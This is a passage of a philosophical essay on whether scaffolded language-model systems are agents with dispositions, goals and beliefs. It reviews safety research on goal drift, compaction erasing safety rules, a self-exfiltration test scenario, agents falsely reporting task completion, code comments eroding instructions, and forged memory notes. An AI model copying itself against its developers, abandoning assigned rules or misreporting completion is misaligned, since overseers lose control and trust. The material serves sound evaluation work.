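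Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that Otto perceives his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. They reply that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto, which is the point in dispute. The contrast is even weaker for a language model. Perrier and Bennett describe such models as "linguistically intermediated", meaning that instructions, memories and observations all reach them as tokens. A model has no separate faculty of recall that would make reading a file seem indirect by comparison. This also leaves the model vulnerable to forged notes, which reach it in the same form as genuine ones.

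### The coupling objection

Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010) includes Clark and Chalmers's paper and a chapter by two of its best-known critics, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. Adams and Aizawa object that Otto's close causal connection with his notebook does not make the notebook part of his mind. A diver depends on her air tank for every breath, but the tank is not part of her lungs. They also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have conventions for reading them, whereas thoughts have meaning without such conventions.

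The main reply is that the case for Otto rested on what the notebook does, not just on its connection to him. The notebook stores information and makes it available to guide action, as memory does, whereas the air tank does not do what lungs do. The notebook does not have to think by itself, any more than a single neuron does. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how finely we describe what memory does. Human memory, unlike a notebook, also blends and reshapes what it stores, and Clark and Chalmers would have to treat such differences as superficial.

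The objection is harder to apply to the calendar system. Otto clearly has a mind without his notebook, so we can ask whether the notebook belongs to it. Nobody has established that the worker model has a mind, and none of the three models is obviously the core of the system. The objection shows that regular use of the notes would not make them part of a model's mind, but it gives no reason to think that any mental states the system has must all be inside the models.

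### Choosing a frame

If an observer can choose where to draw a system's boundary, whether the system is an agent may depend on that choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it always does. They start from a standard definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. Their reference frame is a set of four choices that an observer uses to decide whether a system meets these conditions.

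The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates that a system's boundary is open to choice, since the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can enclose a whole neural network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best policy available to the agent. To identify the source of an action, an observer has to choose which causal variables to consider. Goals require a rule for excluding trivial ones, because even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. Adaptation requires a decision about which changes in behaviour count. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule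 itself has to change.

The dispute over whether language agents are stateless has much the same form. Both descriptions are correct, because the worker's function stays fixed during use while a system that includes the notes changes.

Sceptics are right that no experiment on the calendar system will show that it is an agent independently of any frame, and someone who prefers the narrow boundary has not made a factual error. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. But it applies to people and birds as much as to software, so it gives no special reason to doubt agency in AI systems. Once the frame is fixed, whether the system is an agent depends on facts about the system. For example, if the boundary includes the notes but the models ignore them, the claim that the system adapts would be false.

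Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but their examples show only that an observer has to choose. Some choices may still be better than others. They mention one possible standard, the frame's power to predict or explain. By that standard, someone forecasting months of work on the calendar program should include the notes, while a developer comparing two worker models should leave them out.

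Some philosophers think that a real agent establishes its own boundary. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require an autonomous agent to be the product of its own activity, as a living cell is. They conclude that a language model fails this condition, and add that the model's activity does not even directly affect the model. The second point does not apply to the calendar system, because what it writes in its notes file changes what it later does. The first still applies, because the system maintains a calendar program, while people supply its weights, servers and electricity.

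### What a user talks to

A user who returns to the same assistant for weeks may come to treat it as an individual and even give it a name. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks what that individual could be. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different conversations. He also rejects the machine, because one machine can process many conversations at once and successive replies in one conversation can come from different machines. Congdon (2025) quotes the argument at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

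That leaves two candidates, the virtual instance and the thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a chain of instances in which each receives the conversational history of the one before. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, the virtual instance ends but the thread continues, which is why Chalmers prefers the thread. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, relays his comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world.

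Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to a thread, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, but he does not claim that it has a mind. He accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs too.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend the virtual instance by examining what happens inside a model as it writes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and attention carried its influence forward as the model wrote. If the service switched models after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", the new model could not use the old model's key-value cache, so it would process the text from the beginning and build its own. It might then finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change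 of model replaces the mind-like states wholesale, which strongly suggests successive minds. They grant that this is open to argument, since brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a person.

Beckmann and Butlin are also answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the transcript and the shared weights connect successive steps too thinly for anything to persist through a conversation. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 attention connections to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). But the text and the weights together determine everything the model can draw on through these connections. Beckmann and Butlin themselves say that the same model on another server will rebuild nearly identical states from the transcript, so their argument separates the two views only when the weights change.

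Both views are about conversations, but the calendar system's scaffold discards the context after every call. On the virtual instance view, each call would involve a new individual, and none would last until the next morning. The thread view is easier to extend to this system, because Chalmers describes the link between instances as roughly a memory relation. We could say that one call follows another in a thread if its context includes text that the earlier call stored. The planner, worker and checker would then belong to a single thread, connected by the notes.

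All parts of a thread share a history, but the character can change. Congdon points out that one instruction in the middle of a conversation can turn a helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite apparent beliefs. He also expects that two models alternating tokens would still produce coherent text, though he has not tried it. If he is right, coherent replies are weak evidence that a single individual is producing them.

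### Four changes to the calendar system

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a system can have one without ever showing it. Suppose the calendar system has three. The worker writes long code comments regardless of what is in the notes, so that disposition is stored in its weights. The planner avoids dropping the 2009 format because of the note, so that disposition is stored in memory. The notes also include the instruction "Be careful with time zones". This worker responds by writing extra tests, while another model might leave the time-zone code alone, so the third disposition depends on both the weights and the memory.

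| Change | Long comments (weights) | Support for the 2009 format (memory) | Extra time-zone tests (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, same notes | Lost, unless the new worker has the same habit | Kept, if the new models follow the notes | Likely to change |
| Same models, notes wiped | Kept | Lost, unless tests in the code preserve it | Lost |
| Notes copied to a second system | In the second system only if it has the same worker | In both, if their models follow the notes | In both only if they have the same worker |
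| Two systems share one store | Depends on each system's worker | In both, and changes in both together | In both only if they have the same worker |

Replacing a model can have wider effects than the developer intends. Beckmann and Butlin review experiments in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and named Hitler as a dinner guest. Retraining a worker on a narrow programming task could likewise change the calendar system's behaviour in general, even if its notes stayed the same. The extended thread view would still count it as the same system, so that view requires little for a system to remain the same over time.

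These cases call for experiments that vary the models and the shared memory separately, but few do. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) comes close, using a puzzle whose 16 clues are divided among several workers. Small Llama models whose clues went into a shared, checked table scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times larger that had the same clues and number of calls but no table. When the division left some clues out of the table, the small models' accuracy fell as low as 26%. In another task, where the shared record had to be kept up to date, a working update rule helped only slightly more than a deliberately degraded one, and the difference was clearly above zero for just one of three models. Han measured task success, so the results are only indirect evidence about dispositions, but they suggest that shared memory matters much more in some tasks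 than in others.

Wiping the notes would damage the calendar system's identity more than losing the notebook would damage Otto's. Clark and Chalmers call the information in the notebook a central part of who Otto is, but without it he would still be a particular person with a body and a past. The calendar system's models also run in many other products. After a wipe, only the code and the scaffold's settings would distinguish it from a new installation. The extended thread would break too, except where the code carried earlier work into later contexts.

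A system copied in full, including its models, scaffold and code, starts in the same state as the original. The two are still separate systems, because repairing a bug in one leaves it in the other, and they will diverge as they receive different reports. Chalmers's definition does not stop an instance from having two successors, so the thread forks. To decide which branch is the original calendar system, people would need another criterion, such as which one is allowed to publish the program that users download.

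Sharing a store makes a system's behaviour depend on events outside its own work. Suppose the calendar system shares its notes with a system that maintains an address book, and the address book's checker adds "Drop formats older than 2015." The next morning the calendar planner might schedule the removal of the 2009 format, and nothing in the calendar system's work would explain why. Perrier and Bennett say it is unclear whether agents with a shared model and overlapping stores are distinct or are different views of one system. Intervening on the systems gives a more detailed answer, since editing the notes changes both, while replacing the calendar worker directly changes only the calendar system. The two systems share some dispositions but not others, and whether we count one agent or two depends on the frame.

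### Four conditions for being the same agent

Perrier and Bennett propose four conditions that anything must meet before we can treat it as an agent. Identifiability means we can say what the agent is and distinguish it from its environment and from other agents. Continuity means it stays the same agent while it is running, though it may change in some respects. Persistence means it remains the same agent across separate runs and survives small disturbances. Consistency means its description and behaviour are free of contradictions, and its actions fit its aims.

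The four changes threaten different conditions. Replacing the model but keeping the notes threatens persistence, to a degree that depends on how many dispositions the weights carried. Wiping the notes overnight also threatens persistence but leaves continuity within each day intact. Copying threatens identifiability even if both systems are continuous and consistent, because any description based on their notes and models fits both. A shared store also threatens identifiability, and can damage consistency if the two systems write conflicting lines.

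Perrier and Bennett doubt that memory and tools can make language agents meet these conditions reliably. But they accept that a corporation persists without a body because stable legal practices maintain its identity. The calendar system could have similar practices, such as a registered name, rules about who may edit the notes, and a version history that shows which copy came from which. These would help with identifiability and persistence, but less with consistency, since a model can have the right notes and still act against them.

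*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* offers a way to measure part of this. It distinguishes two scores for the pieces of text that define an agent:

P_weak = the share of periods in which every piece is active at some step

P_strong = the share of periods in which all the pieces are active at the same step

Suppose the notes have grown too long for one context, so the scaffold retrieves only a few lines for each call. Over 20 days, the line about the 2009 format and the line about the public interface both reach some call on 18 days, but they reach the same call on only 11. The weak score is therefore 0.90 and the strong score is 0.55. On the seven days when the lines reach only separate calls, the system might correctly answer separate questions about each rule without ever making a decision with both rules in the same context. In the original calendar system, every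 model receives all the notes, so the two scores are equal. A strong score of 1 would show that the lines were in the same context every day, but not that they affected the decision.

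## How the dispositions of the whole differ from those of its parts

Developers often test a component model by itself, but users deal with the whole system, which can behave quite differently. The calendar system kept supporting the 2009 format because of a line in its notes, and testing the worker model alone would not have revealed this. A scaffold can also suppress a model's tendency, or produce behaviour that the model has no tendency to produce. To compare a system with its parts, we need a stricter definition of a disposition than "a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions".

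### Triggers and manifestations

Everyday words for dispositions are vague about both the conditions and the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of "fragile". Fragile things break when struck, but it is unclear whether twisting or shaking also counts, or whether a collapsing house of cards has broken. Philosophers therefore prefer explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck", which name a trigger (being struck) and a manifestation (breaking). Instead of calling a coding agent "careless", which is just as vague, a developer can check whether it is disposed to delete a failing test when told to make the tests pass.

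On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do M when C happens if and only if it would do M if C happened. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this account in the mid-twentieth century. It does not allow for degrees, although one glass can be more fragile than another. A language model's output is sampled at random, so the natural version for language models uses a probability, P(M | C), such as a 2% chance of deleting the test. But adding a probability does not solve the account's main problem, which is that what an object would do can depend on things other than its own dispositions.

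### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have three standard kinds of counterexample to the simple account. The first is the fink, which changes an object's disposition when the trigger occurs. In C. B. Martin's example from 1994, a device attached to a dead electrical wire detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the simple account wrongly counts it as live. A reverse device would make a live wire go dead at the moment of contact.

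Long-running agents contain something close to the reverse device. When an agent's context fills up, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, warns that compaction can silently erase safety constraints given at the start of a task, because a summary designed to help with the task need not include a rule that has not yet come up. Suppose the calendar system's developer lets the worker keep one context for a whole job, starting with the rule against changing the public interface. Changing the interface would save much effort only in a long rewrite, but a long rewrite also fills the context and causes the scaffold to drop the rule. The worker would therefore obey the rule in every short test but lose it on the long jobs where breaking it would save much effort.

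A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation but leaves the disposition in place. A glass packed in protective material would not break if struck, yet it still seems just as fragile. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses a poison whose victim can still take an antidote. The poison is disposed to kill even though the victim might survive. An output filter can mask a model's disposition in the same way. Suppose the worker writes a server password into the code in 2% of its calls, and a filter removes passwords before the scaffold saves the code. The worker still has this tendency, and a developer who used the same model in a product without the filter would find passwords in the code.

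A mimic produces the manifestation of a disposition in something that lacks the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person called the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, if a scaffold added "List the risks of this change" to every prompt, the worker's reports would always list risks. A reader might conclude that the model is cautious, although it never lists risks without that line.

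| Case | Worker tested alone | Calendar system |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: compaction drops the rule | Obeys the rule | May break it on long jobs |
| Mask: a filter removes passwords | Sometimes writes passwords into code | Saves none that the filter catches |
| Mimic: the scaffold asks for risks | Lists no risks | Always lists them |

Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, proposed an account that handles finks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an object is disposed to do M when C happens if it has an intrinsic property B that, together with C, would cause M if the object kept B for long enough. The live wire has free electrons and would conduct electricity if the device did not remove them. Masks are still a problem for this account, because the packed glass keeps its structure but does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*,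 changes the account further to handle masks. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, argues that no conditional account handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and uses networks of causes and probabilities instead.

Other philosophers defend the simple account. Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply to break when struck. The drawback is that two identical glasses would then have different dispositions if only one were packed.

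For composite systems, specifying what has the disposition resolves much of this dispute. The filter is outside the worker but inside the calendar system, so the worker can be disposed to write passwords into code while the system is not disposed to save them. Lewis makes a similar point about a person who sees yellow when near a certain disc. We can say the disc is disposed to affect the person, the person is disposed to respond to the disc, or the pair is disposed to react when the two come together. In simple cases it makes no difference which we say, but in finkish cases it does. Anyone making a safety claim about a composite system therefore has to state whether the filter, the memory store and the compaction program are part of the system.

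### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers often test a model's safety by giving it a short description of a situation and asking what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that these tests assume, without support, that a model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization. In their example, the model is told that its developers will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. A real agent in the same position would receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about switching to a new model the next day. It would have to work out the relevant facts from these and act by running commands.

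The test measures a disposition to give a certain answer to a description, whereas the danger comes from a disposition to take certain actions in a situation, so both the trigger and the manifestation differ. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that agents interact with their surroundings over many steps and that the scaffold structures the model's reasoning. They consider the evidence preliminary and accept that the assumption could be true.

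To measure how much scaffolds affect models' answers, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models questions about social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Each model answered through a direct call and in three scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions; a multi-agent scaffold; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for several workers and combines their answers. He scored 60,112 answers.

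Averaged over all the models, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each reduced the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce reduced it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. But the effects varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

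The map-reduce result also shows how a scaffold can change a trigger without anyone noticing. When the scaffold split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers received open questions and a final call turned their replies into a choice. In a separate comparison, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, partly because each format needs its own scoring method. The 7.3-point fall therefore describes the whole system's answers, but it is weak evidence that the models themselves had become less safe.

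Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Testing models alone may therefore give a fair picture of the average effect of ordinary scaffolds, but not of how a particular model will behave in a particular scaffold. Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of his test program, and he asks for an independent replication. The map-reduce result held up when he excluded Opus.

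### How rare errors add up

Sometimes a system differs from its model simply because it calls the model many times, which is also why the worker's 3% chance of changing the public interface in one run grew to about 95% over 100 runs. If each call goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error in *n* calls is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

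For the worker that writes a password into the code in 2% of calls, *p* is 0.02. If a filter catches 95% of these errors, again independently, then 5% of them get through and *p* falls to 0.001.

| Number of calls | At least one password without the filter | At least one password with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 18.1% |
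| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Without the filter, a job of 200 calls will almost certainly save a password somewhere, even though 98% of individual calls are clean. The worker and the system have different dispositions because the worker's is triggered by a single call and the system's by a whole job. A developer who tried the worker 20 times would see no errors about two times in three. To reduce the risk over 200 calls to 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.75% of errors.

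These figures assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue in real systems. Suppose the worker writes passwords into the code on every call for 2% of projects and never does so for the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but only 2% of 200-call jobs go wrong instead of 98.2%, and every call in those jobs contains the error. Similarly, a filter that fails to recognise one style of password may miss every password written in that style.

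### Why a likely outcome is not yet a goal

A system can leak a password in 98.2% of long jobs without having the goal of leaking passwords. A leak is likely only because a long job has so many chances for one, and nothing in the system steers towards it. If the developer removed the passwords from the worker's context, the leaks would stop, and the system would not look for passwords elsewhere.

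To have a goal, a system must also tend to reach the same outcome another way when an ordinary obstacle blocks the usual route. Suppose the calendar system normally publishes each new version by uploading it to a download server, and one day the server is down. The worker's upload fails, and it records the failure in the notes. The next morning the planner receives that note and schedules an upload to a backup server. The new version still reaches users, although neither call both met the obstacle and found a way around it. In this case the whole system has a disposition that testing either call alone would miss.

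An experimenter could take down the server to which the system usually uploads new software in half of the runs. If users received the new version in 95% of ordinary runs and 90% of obstructed ones, delivery would hardly depend on that server. But the system might only be following a programmer's rule to use the backup server whenever an upload fails, so the experimenter would also need obstacles that nobody had planned for, such as a changed server password or a full disk. Passing these tests would show that the system's behaviour is organised around an outcome, although a desire may require more than this disposition.

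Persistence is related but easier to measure. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents asked to collect a set number of items would keep going until a separate program had confirmed enough valid, distinct ones. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with gpt-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

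Accumulated errors could explain the fall in success. If an agent had an independent 98.9% chance of getting each item right, it would complete a 100-item task 33% of the time and a 50-item task 58% of the time. The totals alone cannot distinguish accumulated errors from a failure to persist, so Cai and colleagues also measured repeated work, duplicate submissions and false claims that the task was complete. An agent fails to persist if it stops at item 70 and reports success, but not if it makes a mistake there and carries on.

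### Goal-directedness as use of ability

An agent can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which tells us nothing about how strongly its behaviour is directed at the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

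R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of choosing at random, and R_able is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A goal-directedness score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose random choices produce towers 15.0 cm high on average, a model's abilities would allow 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0), or about 0.67.

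The tasks involved stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without being told their heights. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves that error.

To find R_able, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a single block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes with random failures and irrelevant Wikipedia text added. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

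Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Context length did not explain the decline. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it.

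In a separate test of persistence, the tower fell once it reached a set height, and the model could stop or rebuild it. The models' willingness to rebuild broadly matched their goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models. The models also ranked similarly on goal-directedness across the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Encouragement improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance on the tower task, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and discouragement lowered it.

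These models have since been superseded, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. But the scores do show that good results on the separate steps of a task can overstate how well a model will do when it has to combine them. Everitt and colleagues did not test models with memory stores or other agents, but the same method could work for a composite system. A developer could measure the calendar system's planner, worker and checker separately, simulate the best result they could achieve together, and compare it with the system's actual result. A low score would be harder to interpret than one from a single model, because the models might be using their abilities fully while the scaffold failed to pass on what they needed. Everitt and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a model that cannot see how the steps fit together will also score poorly. They checked the logs and found that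 the models nearly always had the right general plan.

### When goals drift

A long-running agent may also move away from its goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) called this goal drift and measured it in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low, while emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as making a profit. If, without this pressure, the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and with it only 60%, its drift score would be 0.2. The researchers tested four models with 20 random seeds each.

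When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means, before returning to its real goal of low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell some it already held.

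To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these random replies. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also bought the wrong stocks when given a history produced by GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after a history of its own.

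*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. All of them except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over for ten steps after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

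A developer who tested Qwen3-235B alone would have seen it keep to its goal, but a system that switched from GPT-4o mini to Qwen partway through would have drifted. The calendar system's developer takes the same kind of risk by giving a new worker the notes and code an older one produced. Other tests of Qwen alone might not have revealed the risk either. Qwen did better than most models when the system prompt and a user's message gave it opposite goals, and it followed the system prompt more often than Gemini did, but it was more prone to drift in several of the other tests.

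The size of the problem depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that set the order of patients in a hospital queue, and most of the models recovered well from an inherited history. In some of the trading tests, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. The researchers count this as drift, but the models may still have had the goal and failed to carry it out.

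Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied an arrangement closer to the calendar system. A coding agent had a rule in its file of standing instructions, and over 12 requests, comments in the code contained arguments against that rule. In one case the rule put speed ahead of a security check, and the comments contained arguments for security. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule instead required the security check and the comments contained arguments for speed, GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift.

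Drift from an instruction can therefore be a return to a tendency the model acquired in training. The instruction masks the tendency at first, and the comments gradually weaken the mask. The researchers themselves attribute the drift to a ranking of values in the models, but they did little causal analysis, and all three conflicts they studied involved security or privacy. A test that checked only the first request, or left out the comments, would have missed most of the effect.

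It can be hard to distinguish drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no general criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring separately whether an agent's operations serve the goal and whether they follow the plan. Its agents build browser games over several hours, with about a thousand model calls and several compactions. On large tasks, all of gpt-6.1-sol's operations followed its original plan at first. In the last quarter only 91.4% did, but all the operations still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote its plan. Leaving the plan is therefore weak evidence of drift, and may be evidence of a goal if the agent changes its route to reach the same outcome. The result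 also shows that repeated compaction does not always erase the goal, though a rule that seldom comes up may be easier to lose than the task itself.

### Group size and collective bias

Adding more copies of a single model can also change what a system tends to do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies populations of agents playing a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, but the group usually ends up using a single word.

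The researchers compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group eventually adopted. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes produced a group preference where individuals had none. Individual agents built on four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

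Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. Larger groups could also reverse an individual preference. An individual Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

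A group can acquire a bias that its members lack at the start. Suppose an agent with an empty memory picks word A half the time and word B half the time, but picks A 60% of the time after a failed match. A test of its first choice would find no bias. In a group, however, many early matches fail. Each failure makes A slightly more common, and agents that remember seeing A are then more likely to pick it again.

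In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can settle the outcome either way. For very large groups, where such luck averages out, Flint and colleagues describe the change with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts those that enter it. The starting shares determine where the group ends up, so large groups reach the same result every time.

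This shows that a group can have a stable disposition that a test of one agent's first choice would miss, and that a test with 24 agents may not reveal what 10,000 will do. Showing that the population is a single agent with a goal would require a separate causal test.

Yet the researchers predicted the group's behaviour from its members. They recorded how likely the model was to pick each word in every possible state of its memory, then used these probabilities to run simulations without calling the model again. The results closely matched real model runs. Component tests can therefore predict the whole system's behaviour if they cover every context the system might produce and the tester knows how the parts interact. That is feasible in a game with two words and a short memory. The calendar system's worker can receive almost any text in its notes and code, so its developer cannot test every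 context and also has to test the system as a whole.

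## Whether written goals and memories amount to desires and beliefs

Suppose tests of the whole calendar system show a lasting tendency to keep the 2009 format working despite obstacles. In the line from its notes, "keep the 2009 format working" then seems to play the role of a desire, and "people depend on it" the role of a belief. Whether the system really wants or believes anything depends on what desires and beliefs are, and philosophers have several competing theories.

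Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, look for an answer that does not require choosing between the theories. They argue that almost all of them imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, and their main example is the Smallville characters. For each theory, the argument has two premises:

1. A language agent stores sentences about its surroundings and its goals, and these sentences affect its behaviour in certain ways.
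2. According to the theory, anything with states that affect its behaviour in those ways has beliefs and desires.

If the theory is true and both premises hold, language agents have beliefs and desires. The first premise is about how the software works, and it fails if stored text has less influence on behaviour than it appears to. The second is philosophical, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have to defend it separately for each theory. Their larger aim is to show that an agent's life can go well or badly for it, but the argument for beliefs and desires does not depend on that conclusion.

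### Behaving like a believer

Dispositionalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have the right set of dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who desires P tends to do things that would bring P about if their beliefs were true, and someone who believes P tends to do things that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly holds that, given its needs, desires and circumstances, a believer is disposed to act as if the belief were true.

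These definitions allow for mistakes. Suppose Isabella's records wrongly state that her café will be closed on Valentine's Day. If she wants the party to happen, she should start looking for another room. The search would waste time, but it is what someone with her desire and false belief would do.

In a language agent, the best candidate for believing P is having a sentence in the memory stream that states P, and the best candidate for desiring P is having one stating that the agent desires P. Isabella's initial description included the goal of holding a party, and the scaffold passed this goal to the model along with a summary of important events. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that she then met every resident of Smallville, invited them and asked what activities they would like, but Park and colleagues report that her invitation reached only 12 of the other 24 characters. Her behaviour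 over the two days was still clearly organised around the party. But a disposition also covers what she would have done in other circumstances, and a single run provides little evidence about that.

Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention towards whatever is relevant to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the Smallville characters' goals do this too, because they influence which new observations the characters respond to.

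Because Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, different belief-desire pairs can fit the same behaviour. The calendar system's planner might want to serve its users and believe that they depend on the 2009 format, or it might want to keep the format whether or not anyone uses it. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by giving the planner reliable evidence that nobody has opened a 2009 file for a year. A planner that wanted to serve users would stop protecting the format, while one that wanted the format for its own sake would continue. If the planner sometimes stopped and sometimes continued, without any pattern, a dispositionalist would have no clear desire to ascribe to it.

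Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational given those beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without Isabella's goal of having a party, little would unify her many conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape.

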